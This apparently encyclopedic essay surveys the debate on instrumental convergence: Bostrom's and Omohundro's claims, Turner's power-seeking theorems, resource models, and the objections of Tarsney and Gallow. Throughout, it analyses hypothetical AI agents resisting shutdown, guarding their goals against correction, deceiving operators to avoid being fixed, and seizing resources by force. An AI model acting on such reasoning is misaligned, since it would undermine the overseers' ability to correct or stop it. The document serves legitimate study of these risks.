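# Whether capable agents converge on the same strategies or diverge in their goals

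## What it would mean for capable agents to converge

In the theory of intelligent agents, convergence is the tendency of agents that start out different to end up alike. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause, such as a person or a program that picks chess moves by looking ahead. Philosophers and computer scientists study convergence mainly because they want to predict what future AI systems will do without first knowing their goals. Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar question for longer, because very different animals have often evolved similar wings or fins.

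Suppose three artificial agents have different goals. One's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, another's is to have proofs of new theorems, and the third's is to have a clean river. Having a goal here doesn't imply feelings, only that the agent picks its actions according to whether they lead to that outcome. What could these three agents come to have in common?

They could come to think alike. Each might begin with fixed habits and end up planning many steps ahead using a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that lets it predict the results of actions. Or they could settle on the same means, so that all three sign contracts for electricity, buy faster computers and guard against shutdown. More strangely, they could come to share the same final goal. For example, the paperclip agent might lose interest in paperclips as it becomes very intelligent, and pursue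 the welfare of living things instead.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the discussion site LessWrong, observes that two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a given problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks still show. Yet when the two strong engines play each other, their goals are opposed, because each is trying to defeat the other.

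### Final goals, instrumental goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. Steel is an instrumental goal for the paperclip agent, so nobody needs to design the agent to value steel for its own sake. The same LessWrong article compares this to an airline passenger, who buys a ticket to get somewhere and need not enjoy buying it. But an instrumental goal can become a final one. Information is useful for leaving descendants, and natural selection gave humans a curiosity that seeks it for its own sake.

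Theorists often work with an idealised agent, the expected-utility maximizer. It has a utility function u, which gives every possible outcome a number according to how good that outcome is by the agent's own ranking. For each available action a, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome o by the probability that a leads to o, adds up the products, and picks the action with the largest sum:

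EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Suppose the river agent rates a clean river at 1, a half-clean river at 0.7 and the present river at 0. A treatment plant with a 60% chance of complete success and a 40% chance of changing nothing scores 0.6. A ban on dumping that is sure to leave the river half clean scores 0.7, so the agent campaigns for the ban. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that this procedure works with any ranking of outcomes, so it describes how an agent reasons but not what it wants. The procedure is still an idealisation. Tarsney doubts the argument that optimisation must turn every capable system into an expected-utility maximiser, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, only a collection of values that different situations trigger.

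If an agent's skill at reasoning can vary separately from how it ranks outcomes, a highly intelligent agent might want almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, since a mind with too little memory couldn't hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

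The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that an agent may exist mathematically for every combination, while some combinations are far more natural than others.

### Bostrom's definition and its two claims

If intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, the behavior of intelligent agents seems hard to predict. Bostrom responded to this problem with the instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He proposed that attaining several things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement,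 better technology and resources. Later writers group most of these under power, roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

The definition contains two claims, connected only by the word "implying". The first is that certain things would help with most goals. The second is that agents will therefore pursue those things. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) makes the same distinction under other names.

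The river agent shows that an agent may not pursue something even when it would be useful. More electricity would help it run more pumps and filters, but if the cheapest way to get electricity were to dam the river, it would not build the dam. Gallow's own example is wealth. A billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try for it, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might well fail. Thorstad has many uses for the money in a bank, but he would not rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with a single goal would also have to weigh what it would have to give up, as Gallow does, but Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank depends on having several goals at once.

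Defenders of convergence grant that a strategy can be useful without being worth pursuing. In the LessWrong article's example, paying the writer $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, which is better than staying at home, but paying someone else $400 would be better still. A strategy counts as convergent only if, for most goals, no plan without it does better. The two camps disagree about how often capable agents would find a useful strategy worth pursuing over the alternatives.

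The two claims also leave open how much power an agent would pursue. Thorstad, for example, hopes for a monthly salary but does not want to rule the world. Anyone who argues that power-seeking agents would disempower humanity therefore needs a further premise about how much power they would seek.

"A wide range of final goals" also needs a definition. Tarsney treats it as ignorance about what an agent wants, and models this by drawing the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, excludes no ranking in advance, and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. The agent then chooses between two situations, one of which gives it more of the supposedly convergent good. The good is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more of it as the one with less, strictly convergent if the agent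 is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Used loosely, "convergence" can mean either a 51% tendency or a near-certainty. Real developers do not choose goals at random, and Gallow notes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary, though he sets the worry aside for the sake of argument.

### Likeness through common descent

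Suppose the three agents all write courteous emails and misdate the same battle. They may have inherited both habits from a single language model on which one company built all three, rather than developed them in pursuing paperclips, theorems or rivers. That would be common descent, which is likeness from a shared origin. Convergence proper means arriving at the same solution independently. Bostrom separated the two when he listed ways to predict a superintelligence. One can reason from inheritance, for example by expecting software copied from a human brain to keep the original's motives, but this doesn't help predict an agent with a different origin. One can also reason from instrumental considerations that would hold for almost any agent.

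Biologists make the same distinction. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, define convergent evolution as the independent evolution of similar traits in different lineages. *Moral realism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of penguins and seals, which both have flippers but did not get them from each other or from a common ancestor. Independence is a matter of degree, however. *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* objects to the common phrase "unrelated lineages" because all organisms on Earth are related, so the test is whether the trait itself arose separately. Showing that it did still doesn't explain why the traits are similar. *Multiple transitions to high l‐DOPA 4,5‐dioxygenase activity reveal molecular pathways*, a study of plant pigments, lists the rival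 explanations: similar selection pressures, narrow limits on the variants that evolution can generate, or chance.

This difficulty is especially serious for language models because their developers train them on overlapping text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four model families from different companies and found that they made the same pattern of errors about the world's writing systems. Shared errors are better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers, because models that learned independently could all reach the right answer but would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. The paper attributes the errors to the one thing the four families had in common, text from the same web. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) found that models agreed closely on the meaning of proverbs across several languages, and it attributes this to shared abstract representations.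 That may be right, but overlapping text could produce the same agreement.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models' internal representations using centered kernel alignment, a score that approaches 1 as two networks represent the same inputs more similarly. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained networks scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the transformer design the models share, before any learning. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and shared data, and is not a sign of a common model of reality. The scores are good evidence for the claim about architecture but weaker evidence for the claim about reality, because two networks could become less similar overall while coming to agree on some features of the world.

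A cleaner test would be to give the same problem to two versions of the river agent, built from different data and on different designs, and see whether both buy pumps.

### Alike and in conflict

Converging on the same means does not make agents' final goals more similar. A diamond may contain no iron, according to the LessWrong article, and an agent that wants diamonds and an agent that wants paperclips may be aiming for worlds with almost nothing in common. Both would still want to move energy around in much the same way.

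Sharing a means can even set agents against each other when resources are scarce. The paperclip agent needs water to cool its steel, the theorem agent needs it to cool its computers, and the river agent wants it left in the river. All three therefore have control of the river as an instrumental goal, which makes them rivals in a dry year. If water were plentiful, sharing this goal would do no harm, and the paperclip and theorem agents might split the cost of a pipe.

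Bostrom's clearest examples concern a superintelligence with no serious competitors. He conceded that when agents are unsure whether they have powerful rivals, strategic considerations change their instrumental reasons in ways nobody fully understood. Gallow adds that the effect of rivals depends on what "power" means. If it means an agent's ability to pursue its own particular ends, there is no general reason to think that one party's gain must be another's loss.

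Agents that share a final goal could still come into conflict. Two agents that both want a river to be clean can divide the work. But if each wants to be the river's sole owner, they cannot both succeed, even though their goals can be described in the same words.

### The positions and the points in dispute

Five positions on convergence recur in the literature.

1. Omohundro, Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that capable agents with very different final goals will adopt many of the same means, because those means serve almost any goal.
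2. Gallow and Thorstad reply that nobody has shown this in a form strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe.
3. Many evolutionary biologists explain likeness by similar selection pressures, and on that view the environment decides what converges, by moving designs uphill on what biologists call a fitness landscape.
4. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies risks from AI, expect capable systems to come to think alike, according to David Krueger, who named the idea in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* and doubts its strong form.
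5. A few writers, among them the philosopher Nick Land and the essayist behind *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, hold that growing intelligence acts on final goals too, so that a goal as simple as paperclips would not survive open-ended reflection.

The camps overlap, and their members disagree with one another. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power by default but doubts that it is very useful for prediction. Taylor rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite thesis, that final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence increases. The sceptics disagree about goal preservation. Gallow's analysis supports Bostrom's view, whereas Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. One can also consistently hold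 that agents come to think alike but that their final goals never converge.

Argument or experiment can address at least two of the points that divide these views. One is whether different goals lead to conflict, or whether agents such as the paperclip agent and the river agent would do better to bargain. Another is what agents do when they share an environment and each has to account for the others' plans.

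The third is whether present AI systems, tested one at a time, already share means and values. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as something that capability and goal-directedness may produce in some circumstances, and looks for it with a test called InstrumentalEval. The test has six groups of tasks modelled on the classic list of convergent goals. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the share of answers scoring above 0.5 is the system's "instrumental rate". This rate measures only what a system writes. A model trained on many stories about machines resisting shutdown may write like those machines without having worked out that survival would serve its goal, so common descent has to be ruled out here as well.

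## The case that agents with different goals adopt the same means

Omohundro first made the case in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that most highly capable AI systems would have strong incentives to do a few of the same things, whatever their designers had built them for. In 2012, Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Both gave a short argument, rather than a proof, for each proposed means. In each case, they imagined an agent with an arbitrary goal but without the means in question, and considered whether it would be less likely to achieve that goal.

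### Survival, goals, intelligence and resources

Survival is the easiest example. The paperclip agent predicts that the world will contain fewer paperclips if its operators switch it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death. Tarsney repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The theorem agent and the river agent can reason the same way, but only if they expect that being switched off would set back their goals. If the river agent expected its operators to replace it with a better river agent, it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

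The argument for goal preservation is that an agent judges its future by the goal it has now. Suppose a programmer offers to rewrite the paperclip agent so that it wants as few paperclips as possible. The rewritten agent would do well at its new goal, but the present agent wants paperclips and there would be fewer of them, so it has a reason to prevent the rewrite. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, point out that if the operators made a mistake when they specified the goal, the system may have an incentive to deceive them so that they never correct it.

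Self-improvement helps because a more intelligent agent finds better plans for whatever it wants. According to the LessWrong article *Instrumental convergence*, an agent can reason this way only if it understands that it is a program and achieves more when it runs on more computing power. Reinforcement could lead an agent to pursue self-improvement without that understanding. If programmers added computing power and the system then did better at its task, training might strengthen the behaviour that accompanied the improvement.

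Omohundro observed that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and energy, and concluded that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had earlier speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers.

According to the LessWrong article, an agent will use every available joule of energy if, for each plan it could follow, there is a better plan that uses one joule more. The paperclip agent meets this condition as long as it can turn energy into paperclips, though it would not tear down a working paperclip factory for the steel. An agent with the task of cleaning one stretch of river and a penalty for side effects would not meet the condition, and would take only what the task needed. According to the article, such agents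 are exceptions that someone would have to engineer deliberately.

All four arguments hold other things equal, which is where Gallow and Thorstad attack them.

### Why convergence should grow with skill

Yudkowsky adds that agents should converge more as they become more skilled, like the chess engines in the LessWrong article. Weak engines can get a puzzle wrong in many different ways, but if the puzzle has a single best solution, improvement pushes every engine towards the same move.

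This holds for puzzles well within the engines' ability, and the article refers to puzzles that a human could solve. In harder positions, a more skilled engine is harder for weaker players to predict. You would have to play as well as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to know exactly where it would move, but you could confidently predict that it would beat you. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly argue that as AI systems become more powerful, their particular plans become harder to predict, while some features of the result become easier to predict.

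The claim concerns broad classes of strategy. By the article's rough test, acquiring resources is convergent if, for at least 90% of utility functions, the best strategy an agent could find is one that acquires more resources. "Mine ore with pickaxes" would probably fail the test, because some other way of getting ore is likely to be better. An agent can also depart from a convergent strategy when that serves its goal. A chess engine mostly protects its pawns, but it will sacrifice one if that makes checkmate more likely.

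Both engines in the chess puzzle have the same goal, so their agreement shows that skill removes differences caused by error, but not differences caused by goals. To extend the example to the paperclip agent and the river agent, they would have to run into the same subproblem while pursuing their different goals. The article supports this with another thought experiment, in which a traveller finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller doesn't know what the structure is for but could guess that intelligent beings built it, because so many purposes require moving energy around efficiently. This is plausible, but it rests on an intuition about how many purposes require this and how many don't.

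### Counting the goals that favour each choice

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this case by counting rather than by intuition. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, but a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 0 cares about little beyond its next step, and a higher γ makes it more patient. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

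Turner and colleagues used the reward function to represent the agent's goal. They kept the environment fixed and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

In one small example environment, an agent has two possible first moves. One leads to state A, where it stays for good. The other leads to a hub, from which it can move to B or C and stay there. The three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up.

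| A | B | C | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | hub |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | hub |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | hub |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | hub |

Going to the hub is the best first move in four of the six cases. If each end state is equally likely to be the best, and n of them lie behind the hub while one does not, the hub is the best first move for n/(n+1) of goals. That share is about 91% with ten end states behind the hub and 99% with ninety-nine. Agents that want different end states behind the hub therefore make the same first move.

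The more patient an agent is, the more likely it is to prefer the hub to A. Suppose every state, including the hub, has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Moving to A earns A's reward at every step, whereas moving to the hub earns the hub's reward once and then the better of B's and C's rewards at every later step. Moving to the hub is worth (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 on average, and the probability that it is worth more than moving to A is 1/2 + γ/6. For a patient agent, that probability is close to 2/3. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the hub's own reward with A's, so it is equally likely to prefer either.

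The proof works by symmetry, so it doesn't need evenly drawn rewards. If A is best under some reward function, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B best, so the agent should go to the hub. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the hub as favour A. Swapping A with C produces a second set that favours the hub, which gives the hub its two-to-one lead. The set of all rearrangements of one reward function is called its orbit, and "most" in these theorems means at least half of every orbit. The count gives each rearrangement equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may choose some more often than others.

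Their measure of power, which they write POWER, is the average reward an agent could obtain from a state if it had to serve many different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its starting state, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the hub has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

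The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3, so for most goals it is not the best choice. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent could do across goals, so large gains on a few goals can raise it, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals favour it.

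The paper became important to people who worry about AI because its results apply to shutdown. A shut-down agent is in a terminal state, which it can never leave. If the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, and can otherwise reach several states in which it could remain, then most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the terminal state. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Even if arbitrary rewards replace the game's usual score, most of them favour not walking into a ghost, because a living player can still reach thousands of other end states. The theorem is weaker about ordinary places, because an agent can pass through them but can't pass through shutdown. A robot tends not to settle for ever on any one spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot.

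POWER also overstates what a real agent can do. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent actually knows. Their example has five end states, and an agent that knows nothing moves at random. With rewards drawn uniformly, its POWER is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once the agent has learned how to reach three of the end states and to 5/6 once it can reach all five. This is a formal counterpart to the argument for self-improvement, since learning increases the agent's power even when the environment stays the same.

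Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, but real tasks are usually only partly observable and trained systems are rarely optimal.

### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They considered any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training. A procedure is retargetable from A to the hub if, whenever a setting sends it to A, some rearrangement of that setting sends it to the hub instead. If each such setting has n of these rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n/(n+1) of the settings in every orbit make the hub at least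 as likely as A.

The result holds for many decision procedures. An agent that picks the worst option by its own utility function, given utilities of 10, 5 and 0, will choose the 0, which is behind the hub in four of the six cases. An agent that chooses at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility, also favours the hub in four cases, each time with a probability above 99%. A satisficer chooses at random among the options above a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always goes to the hub in two cases and is equally likely to go to the hub or A in the other four, so it never favours A. The result fails for an agent that goes to A whatever its setting.

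The perverse agent shows that the tendency comes from the number of end states on each side and doesn't depend on choosing well. Skill still matters, because it affects what training can achieve. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and swords in a temple full of traps. After a thousand steps, far more different screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect optimiser would leave the room under most reward functions. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out under any of the rewards they consider, so changing the reward can't retarget it. If a better explorer stayed for the key, swapping the reward for keys with the reward for swords could make it leave.

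Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. This gives Yudkowsky's claim about skill a second basis, which does apply to agents with different goals. Their speculation comes from analysing a game, not from an experiment in which they trained agents under many rewards.

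The result also depends on what the setting controls. An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the setting only determines which move the agent likes best, four out of five settings lead it to choose another move and die. If the setting determines which final outcome the agent likes best, most settings keep it alive. The theorem predicts survival only for the second kind of agent. Turner and Tadepalli find the first kind less worrying but less useful, and developers presumably want systems they can direct towards outcomes.

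Applying this to real systems requires a further assumption. A trained agent may pursue something other than the reward that trained it, so counting reward functions is not the same as counting goals. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They call this speculation, and Turner later criticised applying such theorems to real AI systems.

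### Regions and resources

End states are an abstract stand-in for the things that Omohundro had in mind, such as matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. An action may require resources, consume them or produce new ones. The model is broad enough to count technology as a resource, and a spaceship can be the resource that opens up a distant region. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states of the regions:

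U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Suppose one region is a meadow and the agent in the theorem is indifferent to it, so that its utility is the same whatever happens there. The agent could still cover the grass with solar panels, which eventually produce more energy than they took to build. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch", meaning that it eventually returns all the resources it uses and yields at least one new one. They prove that if a strategy takes nothing from the meadow, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the strategy leaves idle, the agent can add the cheap lunch and do just as well as before.

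If the agent does just as well with the panels as without them, it is indifferent to building them. It strictly prefers to build them when the extra energy makes a better final state possible somewhere else, for instance by running more computers in the region where it searches for proofs. Losing the grass doesn't count against the panels, because the agent places no value on it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, under very general assumptions, intelligent agents will tend to seize available resources. In their model, an agent trades only as long as trading gains it more than taking what it wants by force. This challenges some earlier writers, who had expected capable AI systems to behave ethically because cooperation and trade benefit them. The agent will also disturb a region where humans live unless its utility function gives some weight to what happens there, and even that may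 not keep the region safe.

The assumptions are stronger than "very general" suggests. Everything in the model is finite, the agent finds the best possible strategy, and having more resources never hinders it. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, whereas real physics has no such boundaries. The model also has only one agent, so a farmer who defended the meadow would be part of the meadow's mechanics, with no plans of her own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that they vindicate Omohundro's argument only to the extent that their model applies to reality, and that anyone who already found the argument obvious will find the theorems trivial.

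### Power as a larger menu of lotteries

Tarsney objects that these theorems assume too much about the agent's goals or its surroundings. Turner and colleagues assume rewards that accumulate step by step, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a world divided into regions. He wanted a result that would hold for any ranking of final outcomes. His agent maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. At any point in the tree, the agent can still choose from a set of lotteries, which we can call its menu. An agent with more power has a larger menu. Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways and tests each with a randomly generated utility function of the kind described earlier, which favours no outcome in advance.

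Suppose a valley has three possible futures: paperclip factories, computers proving theorems, or a clean river. In one situation an agent can only let events take their course, and each future has a probability of 1/3. In another it can do that or make the clean river certain. The second situation offers every option in the first and one more, so it gives the agent greater power under Tarsney's first definition, *inclusion*. An agent that likes the river better than the average future will choose the second situation. Other agents gain nothing from the extra option and choose either situation with equal probability. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, a random agent chooses the second situation with probability 3/4. Tarsney's first proposition generalises this. An agent never does worse with more options, and some utility functions will favour whatever is added, so a random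 agent is more likely than not, though not certain, to choose the larger set.

For the choice to be certain, the larger menu must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose the agent can bring about any lottery that gives each future a probability of at least 0.2. The paperclip agent can then raise the probability of factories from 1/3 to 0.6, and the other agents can do the same for the futures they prefer. Tarsney calls this relation *interiority*, because the smaller menu lies inside the larger one without touching its edge. An agent can always take the best lottery on the smaller menu, shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and remain within the larger menu. Tarsney's second proposition is that any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will therefore choose the larger menu, and that a random agent will do so with probability 1.

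Both relations require one menu to contain the other, which seldom happens in real choices because taking one path usually closes off another. The hub's menu lacks A, which is on A's menu, but it includes B, so if we relabel A as B, the hub's menu contains the relabelled one. Tarsney's third definition, *permuted inclusion*, allows any such relabelling. The result is weaker, because a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger menu but not necessarily more likely.

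His counterexample has three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with the probabilities of the first two outcomes swapped, and the second is an extra option. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, an agent with the opposite preference will go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. Only agents who would have gone down anyway choose the extra lottery.

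The fourth definition, *permuted interiority*, requires the larger menu to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one and to extend beyond that copy in every direction. An agent drawn at random is equally likely to prefer the original or the copy, and the extra options around the copy lead some otherwise undecided agents to prefer the larger menu. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose greater power, though an agent may still choose less if it prefers the outcomes on the smaller menu.

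### Is the result trivial?

Gallow had warned that one can define power so that its usefulness is a tautology. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, and we learn nothing by calling it useful. Tarsney concedes that his first two propositions are elementary, but gives two reasons for thinking them worth having.

The first is that they have implications for how much an agent would risk for more power. Suppose an agent values the factories at 1 and both other futures at 0. Letting events take their course is worth 1/3 to it, and the larger menu in the interiority example is worth 0.6. To choose from the larger menu, it would accept a probability of up to 4/9 of getting an outcome worth nothing. Every agent with any preferences will accept some risk for more power whenever interiority holds, but might not when there is only plain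 inclusion.

Tarsney's other reason is that the propositions cover much of Omohundro's and Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival gives it at least as many options. Free information never removes options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The statistician I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem, that free information never has negative value to an expected-utility maximizer. Money, energy and computing power expand the agent's options in every direction if they help with every end. Tarsney admits that this last step idealises a good deal. The other steps idealise too, since information is rarely free and an agent may have to fight to survive. He argues in defence that Good's theorem is informative even though nobody gets information for free.

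That seems a fair reply to the charge of triviality. It leaves open how often the propositions apply.

### Choices that power cannot rank

Tarsney's fifth proposition limits the other four. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have to choose between two offers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it triple the odds of one outcome, giving that outcome a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 takes the first offer, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 11/12 for the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 takes the second offer, which has an expected value of 1/4, compared with 1/9 for the first.

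Which offer gives more power depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and someone who doesn't know its goals doesn't know that either. Tarsney's conditions on random utility functions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents are easy to please, and also one in which nearly all are hard to please. From this he proves that no ranking of all possible situations can be convergent, even in the weak sense. A forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's goals will sometimes be unable to predict its choices. Predicting them would require knowing something about the process that produced the goals.

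An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, just as some people would hate to hold office. Tarsney thinks this possibility means we cannot be certain about any convergent goal, because the dislike could be arbitrarily strong. Agents could still tend to seek power, because if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power seems no more likely than an attraction to it, and the two would cancel out.

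Ranking becomes easier as the power on offer grows. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so it makes every lottery available, and no agent can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nobody is likely to have such power, but an agent's expected utility changes smoothly as its options change, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most expected-utility maximizers would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to pursue it. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He most wants to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off, but he leaves that calculation to others.

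One agent's absolute power, in this sense, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it.

How much the results predict therefore depends on the agent's circumstances. If a future AI system has a good chance of gaining control over almost everything, the gaps in the ranking hardly matter, and convergence gives a real reason to expect it to try. If AI systems instead live among many others of similar strength, as people do, none of them can hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking more power would be risky and would mean giving up other things they might want, such as a quiet life. Tarsney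 thinks that in that world, convergence on power may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

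## The case that shared means have not been shown

Gallow, like Tarsney, draws an agent's desires at random and asks what the agent would choose, but finds much less support for Bostrom's list. In his model, a world is a complete way that things could turn out. There are finitely many worlds, and the agent's desires give each one a number for how much the agent values it. Every world gets the same number on average, and values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it. How much the agent values some worlds is independent of how much it values the others.

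Gallow's worlds also include the agent's own choices. An agent that wants digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources. A model whose outcomes recorded only the final number of digits would rule that preference out.

### One choice, then several

Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, an agent with random desires making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are. For example, it is as likely to plant a garden as to build a power station.

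With three acts, one can be more likely than the others to come out best. Suppose that one act leads to a known world, while each of the other two is a gamble among four worlds with equal probabilities. The value of a gamble is an average of four numbers, so it tends to be moderate. The value of the sure act is a single number, which is more often very high or very low, and a very high value beats both gambles. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the agent picks the sure act with a probability of about 40% and each gamble with a probability of about 30%. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to:

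‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … )

This number is 1 for the sure act and 1/2 for each gamble. Gallow proves that, when desires are normally distributed, raising it for an act makes the agent more likely to choose that act. The bias is limited. Given three acts, the agent still picks one that leaves nearly everything to chance at least a quarter of the time, because that act is best whenever the other two both fall below average.

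Two more biases arise when an agent makes a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent will soon choose between prizes a and b, and a programmer first offers to rewrite its desires so that it is certain to choose a. The agent can keep its desires and take a, keep them and take b, or accept the rewrite and take a. If it values these options at 6, 9 and 7, it refuses the rewrite and takes b. If the three values are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. The agent accepts the rewrite only if the third is highest, so it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

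The same arithmetic favours choices that lead to further choices, just as it made the hub a better first move than state A for most reward functions. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that predict what they will want at each later step and in agents that commit to a complete plan, though its size may differ between the two.

### Why Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list

Goal preservation is the only item on the list that Gallow's model supports directly, and it has exceptions. In one, an agent's only goal is to press a left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it changes the goal to pressing the right-hand button, and pressing that one changes the goal back. The agent should press the left-hand button and let its goal change, because otherwise it would never press that button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a more practical exception, in which an agent might want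 to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

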